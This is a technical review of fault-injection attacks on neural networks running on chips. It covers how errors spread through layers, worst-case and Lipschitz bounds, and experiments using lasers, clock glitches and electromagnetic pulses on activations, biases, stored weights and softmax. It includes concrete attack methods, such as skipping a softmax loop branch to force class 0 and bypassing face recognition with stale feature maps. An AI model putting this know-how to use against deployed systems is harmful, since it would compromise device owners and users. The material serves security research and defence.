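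Normalisation rescales a layer's values, which can greatly shrink a huge error but may damage the other values. Layer normalisation, which language models commonly use, subtracts the average of the values and divides by their standard deviation. It turns 1, 2, 3 and 4 into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If a fault changes the 4 to 1,000, the results are −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73. The error has shrunk from 996 to about 0.4, but the differences between the other three values have almost vanished. Layer normalisation can also enlarge a small error when the values are nearly equal. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) show in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that its gain is inversely proportional to the standard deviation.

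Batch normalisation, which is common in image classifiers, normally uses averages fixed during training, so when the network is running it multiplies an error by a constant, whatever the error's size.

### What spreads an error

With 3-by-3 convolutional filters, a wrong activation affects only a 3-by-3 patch of the next layer, then a 5-by-5 patch, then 7-by-7. An error in a weight spreads much faster because the layer applies the same filter at every position. On a 32-by-32 image, one faulty filter weight can affect up to 1,024 positions.

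Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, give an example from the first layer of an image classifier. Flipping the sign of one large weight in an edge-detecting filter drastically changed its feature map, and every later layer then had to work with the wrong edges. A second flip in the same filter can undo part of the damage. Flipping the signs of weights w₁ and w₂, which multiply pixels x₁ and x₂, changes the filter's output by

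−2(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

and the two terms partly cancel whenever they have opposite signs. More faults don't always do more harm.

Residual connections, found in ResNets and most language models, let an error bypass layers that might absorb it. A residual block adds its input x to the output φ(x) of its inner layers, so even if ReLU removes the error inside the block, the copy of x carries it forward at full size. If the inner layers have a gain of at most 0.5, the whole block can have a gain as high as 1.5. A stack of these blocks may therefore enlarge errors that the same layers would always shrink without residual connections.

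In a fully connected network, each neuron sums the errors from the whole previous layer. These errors may reinforce one another or cancel out, which accounts for most of the difference between the worst case and the typical case.

### A bound on failing neurons

Testing every possible failure soon becomes impractical. *On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2017) reports that testing every combination of up to five failed neurons took about two months for a network with only 48 hidden neurons. Evaluating a formula that uses just the weights and the layer sizes takes almost no time.

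El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, derived such a formula for fully connected networks with a single output. If some neurons fail, the output changes by at most

C × Σₗ [ fₗ × K^(L − l) × w(L+1) × Πₖ (Nₖ − fₖ) × w(k) ]

The sum Σ runs over the hidden layers l from 1 to L. For each l, the product Π runs over the later hidden layers k from l + 1 to L. When l = L, there are no later hidden layers and the product equals 1.

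| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L | number of hidden layers |
| l | the hidden layer where neurons fail |
| k | a later hidden layer that the error has to cross |
| fₗ, fₖ | number of failing neurons in layer l or k |
| Nₖ | total number of neurons in layer k |
| w(k) | size of the largest weight leading into layer k |
| w(L+1) | size of the largest weight leading into the output |
| K | steepest slope of the activation function |
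| C | largest value, ignoring its sign, that a failing neuron can send |

If a failing neuron outputs zero, C is the largest output the activation function can produce, which is 1 for sigmoid. If the neuron can instead send any wrong value, it is better to treat C as the largest possible error, because a wrong value of −C differs from a positive correct value by more than C.

An error of size C in one neuron reaches each neuron in the next layer through a weight no larger than w, so it changes that neuron's weighted sum by at most wC. The activation function multiplies that change by at most K. Each neuron in the layer after that may receive errors from all N neurons at once. In the worst case, these errors all have the same sign and arrive through the largest weight, so they add up to N times one error. Each hidden layer the error crosses therefore contributes a factor of K × N × w, and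 an error in layer l crosses L − l such layers.

Suppose each layer has 10 neurons, the largest weight anywhere is 0.2, and one neuron fails by outputting zero. Sigmoid's steepest slope is 1/4, so the factor for each layer is 1/4 × 10 × 0.2 = 0.5. Tanh's steepest slope is 1, so the factor is 2.

| Position of the failed neuron | Bound with sigmoid | Bound with tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer | 0.2 | 0.2 |
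| One layer earlier | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Two layers earlier | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Three layers earlier | 0.025 | 1.6 |

Under the same formula, therefore, an error can do the most damage near the end of one network and near the start of the other. El Mhamdi and colleagues measured a similar reversal in small random networks as they varied K. On average, failures farther from the output caused smaller errors when K was below 1 and larger errors when K was above 1. The reversal might happen at a different value of K in another network, because the layer's width and weights also affect the gain.

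The bound also covers faulty weights, since a wrong weight causes an error in the neuron that receives its product. But it is useful only if C is reasonably small. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui prove that no network can tolerate one failing neuron if that neuron may send a value of any size. A fault in a floating-point activation can produce an enormous value, so the bound for a ReLU network without clipping is too large to guarantee anything.

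### The Lipschitz product bound

Another bound treats all of a layer's errors together as a vector e, whose size ‖e‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. The Lipschitz constant of a layer or network is the most it can multiply the size of any change to its input. For a layer's weight matrix W, this constant is the largest singular value, written ‖W‖.

Multiplying the constants of successive layers gives an upper bound for all of them together. If a fault causes an error e in hidden layer l, the logits change by at most

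‖change in logits‖ ≤ ‖W(L+1)‖ × K^(L − l) × ‖W(L)‖ × … × ‖W(l+1)‖ × ‖e‖

where W(k) is the matrix of weights leading into layer k. For a fault in the last hidden layer, only ‖W(L+1)‖ × ‖e‖ remains. Luo and colleagues give K as 1 for ReLU and tanh and 1/4 for sigmoid. Some earlier papers used 1 for sigmoid, which makes the bound four times too large for every layer crossed.

The margin condition then gives a guarantee. The answer cannot change if

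margin ≥ √2 × the bound on the change in the logits

The √2 covers the worst case, in which the fault lowers the top logit and raises the second-highest by the same amount. With a margin of 1.7, a change in the logits smaller than 1.2 can't alter the predicted class.

If this bound is below 1, an error must shrink on its way to the output. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, calculated tighter bounds of the same kind for randomly generated networks. Their lowest bound for a 20-layer network was 0.30, so any change to its input shrinks to at most 30% of its original size by the output. For a 50-layer network, their lowest bound was 37, which leaves open whether errors grow or shrink.

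### Why a high upper bound does not make early faults worse on average

When the factor for each layer is above 1, both bounds rise with every layer between the fault and the output. Both are worst-case limits, so they don't show that earlier faults usually do more damage.

An error's size can change greatly on its way to the output. For example, a network might have layers of 500 ReLU neurons, the size used in the 2018 simulation, with each weight set randomly to 0.05 or −0.05. An error of size 1 in one neuron then changes each of the 500 weighted sums in the next layer by 0.05. If half of those neurons are inactive, about 250 pass the change on, and the combined size of their changes is √250 × 0.05, or about 0.8.

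| Measure | Factor per layer | After three layers |
|---|---|---|
| El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's worst case | 25 | 15,625 |
| Lipschitz constant | about 2.2 | about 11 |
| Typical error, half the neurons inactive | about 0.8 | about 0.5 |

Both bounds allow the error to grow, but the typical error halves. With weights of 0.08 instead of 0.05, the typical error would roughly double over three layers. Trained weights are not random, so these figures only illustrate the difference, but they suggest that a small change in the weights could reverse the ranking of early and late layers.

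The Lipschitz product is too high because it is calculated as if every layer stretched the error as much as it can. According to *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (2022), a layer's constant depends on the single direction in which it stretches vectors the most. An error stretched as much as possible by one layer will rarely point in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Syed and Hu call the product "overly conservative" and add that it makes little use of the shape of the activation functions.

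*Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) compared the product of the layers' maximum gains, which is an upper bound on the whole network's gain, with the largest gain measured. For a small network with two inputs, the product was 389, but the largest gain found across a million sampled inputs was 144. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the product exceeded the largest gain measured on real images by about 40 orders of magnitude. Language models usually don't have a product bound, because standard attention, the operation that combines information from different words, has no fixed limit on its gain.

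The largest gain measured on real inputs is still a worst case. In the random ReLU networks that El Mhamdi and colleagues tested, the error on the worst input was about a hundred times the average across inputs. Both figures are for failures of the most harmful neurons. Their average-case formula uses average weights instead of the largest ones but still ignores the weights' signs, so it doesn't account for positive and negative errors cancelling out.

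Galil and colleagues recommend attacking early layers, but they mention the Lipschitz product "only as motivation, not as a proof". Their main evidence is experimental, and it has exceptions. One of their language models, Qwen3-4B, was easier to damage when they could choose weights from any layer.

### Why late faults are not always worse either

*On the Resilience of RTL NN Accelerators* (2018) found that transient faults did more damage nearer the output, and attributed this to fewer activation functions being left to mask them. In the same network, simulated permanent defects in the circuit did more damage farther from the output. The layers near the output were smaller and ran for fewer clock cycles, so a permanent defect there had less time to corrupt the calculation.

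An error in a later layer also has fewer layers left in which to grow or spread. *Fault Attacks on ML-based Quantum Control and Error Correction* (2025) notes that, in a small network that reads the states of quantum bits, a fault in the middle layers passes through fewer activation functions than one in the first layer, but also has fewer input values to corrupt. The same paper suggests that softmax tends to absorb modest errors in the output layer. Softmax does this for the probabilities, but it keeps the classes in the same order, so the predicted class stays the same only if the error is too small to overcome its lead over the other classes.

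Li and colleagues found that faults in later layers were more likely to change the answer in two image classifiers, AlexNet and CaffeNet. Both use normalisation in their early layers, which reduced large errors there. In NiN, a third network without normalisation layers, the risk was roughly the same throughout. This suggests that the pattern in the first two networks came at least partly from the position of their normalisation layers, not just distance to the output.

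In more recent studies too, the most vulnerable layers aren't consistently at one end of the network. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) injected transient faults into one layer at a time in five convolutional networks and found that the location of the most vulnerable layers varied between networks. For language models, *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) found that the output head, which scores every possible next word, was especially vulnerable, while layer normalisation was relatively robust. But in Llama3.2-3B, a model with about three billion weights, the first layer was also highly vulnerable, with an error rate of almost 0.3. The rate fell quickly in the following layers and then levelled off.

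## Experiments on chips: faults in hidden layers and stored weights

The network that Breier and colleagues put on a chip in 2018 was far smaller than the one they simulated. It had 19 inputs, 12 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, and was random rather than trained. They wrote three versions for an 8-bit microcontroller, with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh in the hidden layer and softmax in the output layer.

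The researchers fired the laser once during each run of an activation function and changed the pulse's timing between runs until they had covered every instruction. When the network's answer changed, they used the pulse's timing and the compiled program to work out which instruction the processor had skipped. Only a spot covering about 0.04% of the chip's area responded to the laser.

### How one skipped instruction changes a neuron

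In the ReLU program, if the weighted sum z is positive, the processor copies it to the output and then jumps over the instructions that set the output to zero. The laser made the processor skip this jump, so it copied z to the output and then overwrote it with zero.

Sigmoid and tanh both calculate an exponential of a negative number, and the laser made the processor skip the step that puts in the minus sign. For a sigmoid neuron with correct output y, the faulted output is

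1 / (1 + e^z) = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) = 1 − y

and for a tanh neuron it is

2 / (1 + e^(2z)) − 1 = 1 − 2 / (1 + e^(−2z)) = −y

| Activation function | Faulted output | Effect when z = −2 | Effect when z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | none, the output is already 0 | 2 becomes 0 |
| Sigmoid | 1 − y | 0.12 becomes 0.88 | 0.88 becomes 0.12 |
| Tanh | −y | −0.96 becomes 0.96 | 0.96 becomes −0.96 |

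The ReLU fault does nothing to a neuron that is already inactive, so an attacker who picks neurons at random wastes some of the faults. This probably helps to explain why, in the team's later simulation, the attacker had to fault about three quarters of the ReLU neurons to succeed more than half the time, but only half of the sigmoid or tanh neurons.

With any of these faults, a neuron still outputs a value it might have output for another image, which limits how far one fault can move the logits.

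Faults in softmax produced no usable output, so all the useful faults were in the single hidden layer.

### Skipped instructions in a complete convolutional network

Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues (2023), in *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks*, attacked a trained network at several points. The network ran on a 32-bit microcontroller, used 8-bit numbers and sorted small pictures of clothes into ten classes. It had two convolutional layers, with 32 and 48 filters, followed by a fully connected hidden layer of 24 neurons and an output layer. Without faults, it correctly classified 77% of the 100 pictures used for the attacks. The researchers used both a laser and electromagnetic pulses to skip one instruction per picture, and the program sent a signal to help them time the fault.

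Gaine and colleagues began with the first convolutional layer. The processor works through the layer's 32 filters in a loop, and an instruction at the end of each round sends it back for the next one. Skipping that instruction ends the loop before the chip calculates the remaining filters. Ending the loop at the first filter cut accuracy to about 10%, no better than guessing. From the 17th filter on, ending it made little difference, and accuracy stayed between 75% and 82% in simulations with five sets of pictures. The researchers suggest that the network has more filters than it needs and that the first ones capture most of the useful features.

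When the loop ends at one of the first filters, the working memory still holds the previous picture's feature maps. The rest of the network processes these old values and repeats its previous answer. An intruder could use this to get past a face recognition system right after an authorised person. Clearing the memory between pictures would prevent this.

The damage also depends on how the program organises the calculation. In a simulation where the fault skipped one filter instead of ending the loop, accuracy dropped by up to 20%, depending on the filter. Another simulation used a different software library, which turns the convolution into a matrix multiplication. Skipping one instruction in the first convolutional layer made the network classify 98 of the 100 pictures as "T-shirt".

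The next target was a bias in the fully connected hidden layer. This is the last hidden layer, which an attacker following the 2018 advice would choose. The fault made the processor store a memory address in place of the bias, which gave the neuron a far larger value than normal.

| Neuron with the wrong bias | Accuracy in simulation | Accuracy with laser | Accuracy with electromagnetic pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
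| None | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| First | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Second | 26% | 26% | 37% |
| Third | 40% | 41% | 56% |
| Fourth | 28% | 28% | 35% |

The 2018 simulations suggested that an attacker had to fault at least half of the last hidden layer, but here faulting one neuron in 24 was enough to make about half of the correct answers wrong. The size of the error probably explains the difference. The 2018 faults kept each neuron's value within its normal range, whereas a very large bias can outweigh everything else that reaches the logits. In simulation, resetting any bias that pushed its neuron's value beyond a fixed limit restored normal accuracy.

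A wrong bias also favours particular classes. With a fault in the first neuron, the network classified about 50 of the 100 pictures as "T-shirt". Gaine and colleagues conclude that an attacker can force a prediction by choosing which bias to fault, but the network still put about half of the pictures in other classes.

Faults in the same layer's ReLU did less damage. The team could either force the output to zero, as in 2018, or stop the program from zeroing negative values. In their simulations, letting negative values through caused more errors, so they tried this on the chip. Accuracy fell only to 74% with the laser, but to 61% with electromagnetic pulses, which also forced some outputs to zero.

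These results do not rank the layers. The worst fault in the first convolutional layer removed almost all of its filters, while the bias fault changed a single neuron. Damage within one layer ranged from almost none to complete failure, depending on which instruction the processor skipped and when. The team also did not try the same faults in the output layer.

### Aiming at the last layer and hitting others

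Attackers have much less control over a commercial chip whose inner workings are secret. In *Practical Electromagnetic Fault Injection on Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Bhasin, Jap and colleagues (2025) tested a USB stick with a processor built to run neural networks. They loaded a small convolutional network that recognises MNIST digits and tried to make it give any wrong answer.

They wanted to hit the last layer, either just before softmax or during it. But their timing signal came from the small computer that controlled the stick, and the network took a slightly different time on every run. They could not tell when softmax was running, so they sent bursts of pulses that covered the whole calculation. When they compared the values inside the network with the correct ones, they found three patterns:

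| Where the errors appeared | Size of the errors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | small changes to about 300 values | the later layers absorbed them |
| After the ReLU of the second convolutional layer | 1.06 on average, 6.09 at most | wrong answer |
| First fully connected layer | values such as −1.5 became 2046 | wrong answer |

In the example for the first fully connected layer, the network correctly read a "5" with a probability of 98% before the fault. The fault moved all of the probability to "2". The example for the second convolutional layer was less extreme, with "3" at 34% and "5" at 24% after the fault.

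The errors closest to the input were harmless, which is consistent with the 2018 argument, but they were also the smallest because they affected only the mantissa. The errors in the first fully connected layer were hundreds of times larger than those after the second convolution. An error of 2,000 in the first convolutional layer might also have changed the answer, but no such fault occurred.

Bhasin and colleagues then repeated faults whose settings they had recorded during the search. Out of 100 repetitions, 47% had no successful effect, 32% caused a system error and 21% produced a wrong answer. These figures measure how reliably an attacker can reproduce a working fault. A new attacker would succeed much less often at first, because the search took ten million injections and most of the resulting faults were crashes or other failures. The 21% includes wrong answers from both layers, so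 it does not show which layer is easier to attack.

A later study of the same device shows why locating the fault matters. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, whose authors include Breier and Hou, used single pulses and three larger networks trained on ImageNet. At a sensitive spot on the chip, between 18% and 31% of the pulses cut accuracy to below 5%, and it stayed there until the researchers reloaded the model. This also happened when they fired the pulse while the stick was idle, so the fault must have changed something in memory, which could have been the weights, the program or the settings that tell the chip how to scale its numbers.

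The researchers recorded all the logits in 22 of these failures. In 12 cases, logits reached the limits of the chip's number format, and the network gave the same answer for every picture. In the other 10, the logits stayed within their normal range, but the network strongly favoured a smaller set of classes.

When the pulse fired during the run, VGG-11 lost part of its accuracy without collapsing in 41 of 256 trials, compared with one trial for ResNet-18 and seven for ResNet-50. The researchers suggest that VGG-11's wide fully connected layers may make it less sensitive to a wrong value. They could not test this because the timing of their pulses varied by milliseconds, too much to tell one layer from another.

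### Random and chosen activations on a graphics processor

In *Lightning* (2021), Qiu, Sun and colleagues used software controls for voltage and clock speed to cause transient faults in networks running on three Nvidia graphics cards. They assume the attacker controls the software that manages a cloud server but cannot read the customer's memory.

Random faults did little damage, so the researchers looked for the most sensitive activations. In a simulation, they flipped the bits of each value in every feature map one at a time and calculated how much each flip increased the network's error. They then chose the ten values with the highest average effect and timed the faults to hit them. The search could pick values for one picture or a single set for all pictures. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, on one card, a GeForce GTX 1650.

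| Network and pictures | Accuracy before | Loss from random faults | Loss with one set of targets for all pictures | Loss with targets chosen for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST digits | 98.2% | 4.2 | 71.9 | 78.3 |
| AlexNet, MNIST digits | 98.7% | 1.9 | 64.7 | 72.4 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 97.6% | 3.5 | 61.6 | 66.5 |
| MobileNet, Yale faces | 98.8% | 6.8 | 63.0 | 72.7 |

Across all three cards and both kinds of search, the average loss was 64.5 points. The researchers also tried to make LeNet-5 classify one digit as another digit of their choice and succeeded 67.9% of the time.

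Choosing the right activations therefore multiplied the damage by about 9 to 38, although the random and chosen attacks may also have differed in how many faults they caused. Choosing them requires a complete copy of the network, which an attacker who cannot read the customer's memory would have to get some other way, for example by downloading a public model. The attacker can reuse one set of targets without knowing which picture comes next, which reduces the damage by only about six points on average.

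Qiu and colleagues picked the most sensitive values from all layers combined, so their accuracy figures do not separate early layers from late ones.

### A clock glitch at every moment of the run

In *Derailed*, Ordoñez and Yang compared positions more directly. They ran three ImageNet classifiers that used 8-bit numbers on an accelerator built from reconfigurable circuits. They disturbed the accelerator's clock for two cycles at each of thousands of moments throughout the calculation, and measured the accuracy on 300 pictures for each moment.

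In all three networks, accuracy dropped most when the glitches occurred near the end of the run, while the chip was calculating the fully connected layer. It fell to 10% in ResNet-50, 15% in MobileNetV2 and 20% in InceptionV1. These networks have only one fully connected layer, the output layer, so the glitches directly changed the logits.

Ordoñez and Yang attribute this to ReLU and pooling, which can remove an error from a convolutional layer at several points but cannot remove one from a logit.

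The accelerator also works through the classes in order, up to 16 at a time, so the timing of a glitch determines which classes it affects. In a larger test with 30,000 pictures, the researchers timed the glitch to favour a particular group of classes, and the share of answers in that group reached 81% for InceptionV1, 92% for MobileNetV2 and 93% for ResNet-50. They did not need to know the weights. They found the right moment by trying different delays and watching the answers, which partly solves the timing problem that Dumont and colleagues raised. But the accelerator sent a signal when each run began, and an attacker without that signal would need to detect the start from the chip's power consumption.

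This is the clearest support from a chip experiment for attacking close to the output. It goes further than the original advice, because the best target came after the last hidden layer, in the weighted sums that produce the logits. But an attacker who injects a fault at a random moment would seldom hit those sums. According to Ordoñez and Yang's timing measurements, the output layer takes up only about 0.4% of the run in ResNet-50, 0.5% in InceptionV1 and 1.2% in MobileNetV2.

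### Damaging blocks of stored weights

Two of the researchers who gave the 2018 advice later took part in an experiment that seems to contradict it. In *The Weight of a Bit* (2026), Breier and colleagues attacked stored weights instead of a calculation. They tested ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and VGG-11, all trained on ImageNet, with each network's weights stored in four formats: 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point numbers, and 8-bit and 4-bit integers.

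Their memory chip held only 4 MB, so they divided each network into 4 MB segments. They wrote a segment to the chip, hit it with one electromagnetic pulse and read the damaged data back. They then put the damaged segment into an otherwise intact network and ran it on a separate graphics processor, which they did not attack. They repeated this for different segments, producing 352 damaged networks. The setup represents an attacker who reaches a device's external memory before or during startup.

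A pulse flipped between 6% and 8% of the bits on average, whichever format the weights were in. The large differences in accuracy therefore came from how sensitive each format was to flipped bits.

The table gives the accuracy after damage to a segment at the front, middle or back of the network. Guessing would score 0.1%. Breier and colleagues report the first five columns of figures. The sizes in the last column are calculated from the number of weights in each network, assuming that the team divided the networks into segments in order from front to back. This calculation gives the right number of segments in every case and matches the only final segment size they report, 1.4 MB for 16-bit VGG-11.

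| Network and format | Segments | Undamaged | Front | Middle | Back | Size of final segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 8-bit integer | 3 | 68.77% | 0.07% | 0.68% | 6.37% | 3.1 MB |
| ResNet-34, 8-bit integer | 6 | 72.58% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 53.05% | 0.8 MB |
| ResNet-50, 8-bit integer | 7 | 75.24% | 0.15% | 5.20% | 49.10% | 0.4 MB |
| ResNet-50, 4-bit integer | 4 | 74.68% | 0.12% | 0.17% | 22.19% | 0.2 MB |
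| VGG-11, 32-bit floating point | 127 | 68.31% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% | 2.8 MB |
| VGG-11, 16-bit floating point | 64 | 68.34% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.84% | 1.4 MB |
| VGG-11, 8-bit integer | 32 | 68.19% | 0.15% | 68.14% | 54.13% | 2.7 MB |
| VGG-11, 4-bit integer | 16 | 68.16% | 0.07% | 65.03% | 20.21% | 3.4 MB |

Corrupting weights at the front reduced every network's accuracy to chance and did more harm than corrupting weights at the back in all eight cases, though the difference for 32-bit VGG-11 is too small to be meaningful. The front is clearly the best target for an attacker who can corrupt one 4 MB segment of stored weights.

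The collapse in accuracy after a pulse in the first segment does not show that an early layer is more fragile than a late one. The segments contain equal numbers of bytes, and early convolutional layers are small, so the first segment covers many layers. If the weights are stored in order, the first segment of 8-bit ResNet-34 holds the first 20 of its 34 layers and part of the 21st, while the final segment holds the output layer and about an eighth of the last convolutional layer. A pulse in the first segment would therefore have damaged 20 layers at once, and accuracy might have collapsed because of the number of damaged layers rather than their position.

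The final segments also hold only what was left over, so most of them are smaller than the others. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 still classified about half of the pictures correctly after damage at the back, but their final 8-bit segments are only about a fifth and a tenth of the full size, respectively. In ResNet-50, the final segment covers less than a fifth of the output layer. ResNet-18 has a nearly full final segment, and its accuracy fell to 6.37%. With only three networks, this could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the back layers seem resilient partly because less damage was done there.

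VGG-11 gives better evidence about the back of the network, because its final 8-bit segment is 2.7 MB and covers more than two thirds of the output layer. With that segment damaged, the network still classified 54.13% of the pictures correctly, so heavy random damage to the output layer's weights does not make the network useless, at least for this network and format.

Its middle segments need a different explanation, since damage there barely affected 8-bit VGG-11. The network has 11 layers with weights, and the ninth, its first fully connected layer, takes up about 98 MB of the 127 MB total in the 8-bit format. A 4 MB segment covers about 4% of this layer, and Breier and colleagues estimate that a pulse changed only about 0.6% of the layer's weights. The first segment, by contrast, contains five whole convolutional layers and most of a sixth, and a pulse there corrupted a much larger share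 of each. The middle segments are also close to the output in layer order, since they are in the middle only by byte count.

Damage also varied within each segment. The pulse corrupted the first 2 MB of the memory heavily and the rest much less. This pattern was almost the same each time, even on different days, so averaging over repeated pulses would not remove it. If the team loaded each segment from the start of the memory, the earliest layers of every network were in the worst-hit half. For 8-bit ResNet-34, that half would contain at least the first 15 layers.

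The floating-point results are of little use for comparing positions because damage to nearly any segment made accuracy collapse. In the 32-bit format, about 1.3% of the weights in a damaged segment became "not a number", or roughly 13,000 weights in a full segment. Any sum that includes such a value also becomes "not a number", and the next layer passes it on to all its neurons. The 16-bit format produced about a tenth as many of these values, but accuracy usually collapsed there too. The exception in the table is the short final segment of VGG-11, where accuracy stayed at 62.84%.

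The table also leaves out eight of the sixteen combinations of network and format: all the floating-point ResNets and the 4-bit versions of ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. Breier and colleagues omitted them because this much damage to any segment, at the front or the back of the network, left accuracy too low for a comparison to mean much.

### Which experiments compare layers

| Experiment | What the fault changed | Duration | Comparison of layers |
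|---|---|---|---|
| Breier and colleagues, 2018 | output of one hidden neuron | transient | none, only one hidden layer |
| Gaine and colleagues | a convolution loop, a bias as the chip loaded it, or a ReLU | transient | two layers, but with different faults |
| Bhasin and colleagues | values inside three layers | not established | three layers, but with errors of very different sizes |
| *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* | unknown, but often something stored | mostly persistent | none, timing too imprecise |
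| Qiu and colleagues | random or chosen activations | transient | none, all layers pooled |
| Ordoñez and Yang | multiplications and sums | transient | the whole run, with the same glitch at each moment |
| Breier and colleagues, 2026 | 4 MB segments of stored weights | persistent | front, middle and back, but not single layers |

Only the last two experiments each applied one kind of disturbance along the whole network. The clock glitch did the most damage at the output, while the pulse on stored weights did the most at the front of the network.

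Both findings can be right, because the same disturbance affects a different share of each layer. A glitch of two clock cycles can corrupt 16 of the 1,000 logits, and one logit that is much too high is enough to change the answer. In a large convolutional layer, the same glitch affects only a few positions in some of the feature maps, and later layers may remove the error. A pulse on the memory instead corrupts about 15% of the bytes in a segment, and at the front those bytes belong to many layers.

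The attackers also need different kinds of control. The one who glitches the clock must time the glitch to a period lasting about 1% of the run or less, and must do this for every picture. The one who damages the memory can succeed with a single pulse and doesn't need to time it to a particular layer, but must find out where the early layers are stored.

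## Experiments on chips: faults in the final decision step

A ten-class image classifier produces ten logits, and a short piece of code turns them into an answer. This decision step is an attractive target because it handles few values, each value corresponds to a known class, and no later layer can mask an error. The code also depends little on the rest of the network. Softmax over ten classes runs the same instructions whether the network has two hidden layers or fifty, so an attack on one network should work on any other that uses the same code.

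In their 2018 laser experiment, Breier and colleagues got no usable wrong answer from softmax. They also described an attack on the output layer but did not carry it out.

### One flipped bit in a logit

One example is a logit of 2.43, which an 8-bit microcontroller stores in four 8-bit registers. In floating-point form, 2.43 is 1.215 × 2^1, and the exponent 1 is stored as 128, or 10000000 in binary. Flipping the bit worth 8 changes 128 to 136, so the logit becomes 1.215 × 2^9 = 622.08. If the other logits stay the same, the network predicts that logit's class.

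Other flips in the same exponent would also raise the logit:

| Exponent bit flipped | New logit |
|---|---|
| worth 1 | 4.86 |
| worth 2 | 9.72 |
| worth 4 | 38.88 |
| worth 8 | 622.08 |
| worth 16 | about 159,000 |
| worth 32 | about 10^10 |
| worth 64 | about 4 × 10^19 |
| worth 128 | almost 0 |

Seven of these eight flips would succeed against a rival logit of 4.0, but this result depends on the starting value of 2.43. For a logit from 1 up to 2, the stored exponent is 01111111, so every flip either shrinks the logit or makes it infinite or invalid. If the logit is negative, a larger exponent makes it more negative. The attacker therefore needs a rough idea of the target's logit, which changes with every picture.

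Softmax can also overflow, because the largest 32-bit floating-point number is about e^88.7. A program that calculates e^622 directly in this format gets infinity, then divides infinity by infinity. Many programs avoid this by first subtracting the largest logit from every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Without that safeguard, the attacker would do better to flip the bit worth 4, because e^38.88 does not overflow.

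The proposal also assumes great precision. The attacker has to know which register holds the exponent of the right logit, hit it while the logit is there, and change one bit without disturbing its neighbours. *Fault injection attacks on SoftMax function in deep neural networks* (Bhasin, Jap and Won, 2021) followed up with a preliminary analysis of single-bit faults. The attacks that have worked on softmax in real chips need much less precision, because they make the processor skip an instruction instead of changing a particular bit.

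### Stopping softmax after the first class

A simple softmax program first sets the stored result for every class to zero, then runs two loops. The first loop goes through the classes in order, calculates e^y for each logit y, stores the result and adds it to a running sum. The second loop divides each stored result by the sum.

Fukuda, Yoshida and Fujino (2022), in *Fault Injection Attacks Utilizing Waveform Pattern Matching against Neural Networks*, attacked this calculation on an 8-bit microcontroller with a clock glitch. According to Hommes and colleagues, the glitch made the processor skip the branch instruction that sends it back for the next class. The first loop therefore ended after class 0, and the second loop calculated

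class 0: e^(y₀) / e^(y₀) = 1

every other class: 0 / e^(y₀) = 0

The logit y₀ cancels out, so it doesn't matter how unlikely class 0 was. A fault in a hidden layer has to overcome the margin, whereas this one discards the other classes' scores. *A Countermeasure to Glitch-based Fault Injection Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) gives an example from a later version of the attack. Before the glitch, the network correctly gave "1" a probability of 99.995%. The glitch raised the probability of "0" from about one in nine billion to 1.

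The same paper reports that Fukuda and colleagues' attack succeeded in getting 98.6% of pictures misclassified as class 0. *Clock Glitch Fault Attacks on Deep Neural Networks and Their Countermeasures* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the result as an accuracy of 11.2%. The two figures are consistent if about a tenth of the pictures belonged to class 0, since the attack leaves those answers correct.

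This result largely answers the 2018 failure, because the glitch leaves valid probabilities that add up to 1. Both teams used 8-bit microcontrollers from related product lines, so neither softmax nor that kind of chip rules out a useful fault. It is unclear why the laser didn't expose the same weakness. The objection that softmax never changes the order of the classes doesn't apply to the glitch either, because it holds only if softmax finishes.

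Lee and colleagues repeated the attack on a 32-bit microcontroller. They tested a small fully connected network on MNIST and three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They also attacked two-class networks that distinguished "0" from "1" or dogs from cats. These networks have a single sigmoid output neuron. The glitch turned its output y into 1 − y by causing the same kind of instruction skip as the laser fault of 2018.

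| Network | Ten classes, before | Ten classes, after | Two classes, before | Two classes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 95.88% | 16.09% | 100% | 1.20% |
| InceptionNet | 91.66% | 10.61% | 96.25% | 1.10% |
| ResNet | 88.38% | 10.92% | 91.00% | 4.40% |
| VGGNet | 93.30% | 10.00% | 90.45% | 1.75% |

With ten classes, a network that always outputs "class 0" is about 10% accurate. The fully connected network did slightly better because the glitch sometimes failed, so it still classified 7.77% of the other digits correctly.

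The two-class accuracies for the convolutional networks are lower than a reversal alone can explain. Replacing y with 1 − y also corrects the network's mistakes, so VGGNet's accuracy should have fallen to 9.55%, not 1.75%. Runs in which the chip crashed may account for some of the difference, but Lee and colleagues don't explain it.

The attacker in the 2018 simulation needed to cause the same sigmoid error in at least half of the last hidden layer's sigmoid neurons, whereas in a two-class network one such error in the output layer reverses nearly every answer. But that output layer has only one neuron, so this rough comparison again doesn't separate the effect of a layer's position from that of its size. Lee and colleagues state that faults in the output layer are more likely to succeed than faults in hidden layers, but they did not test this by glitching a hidden layer.

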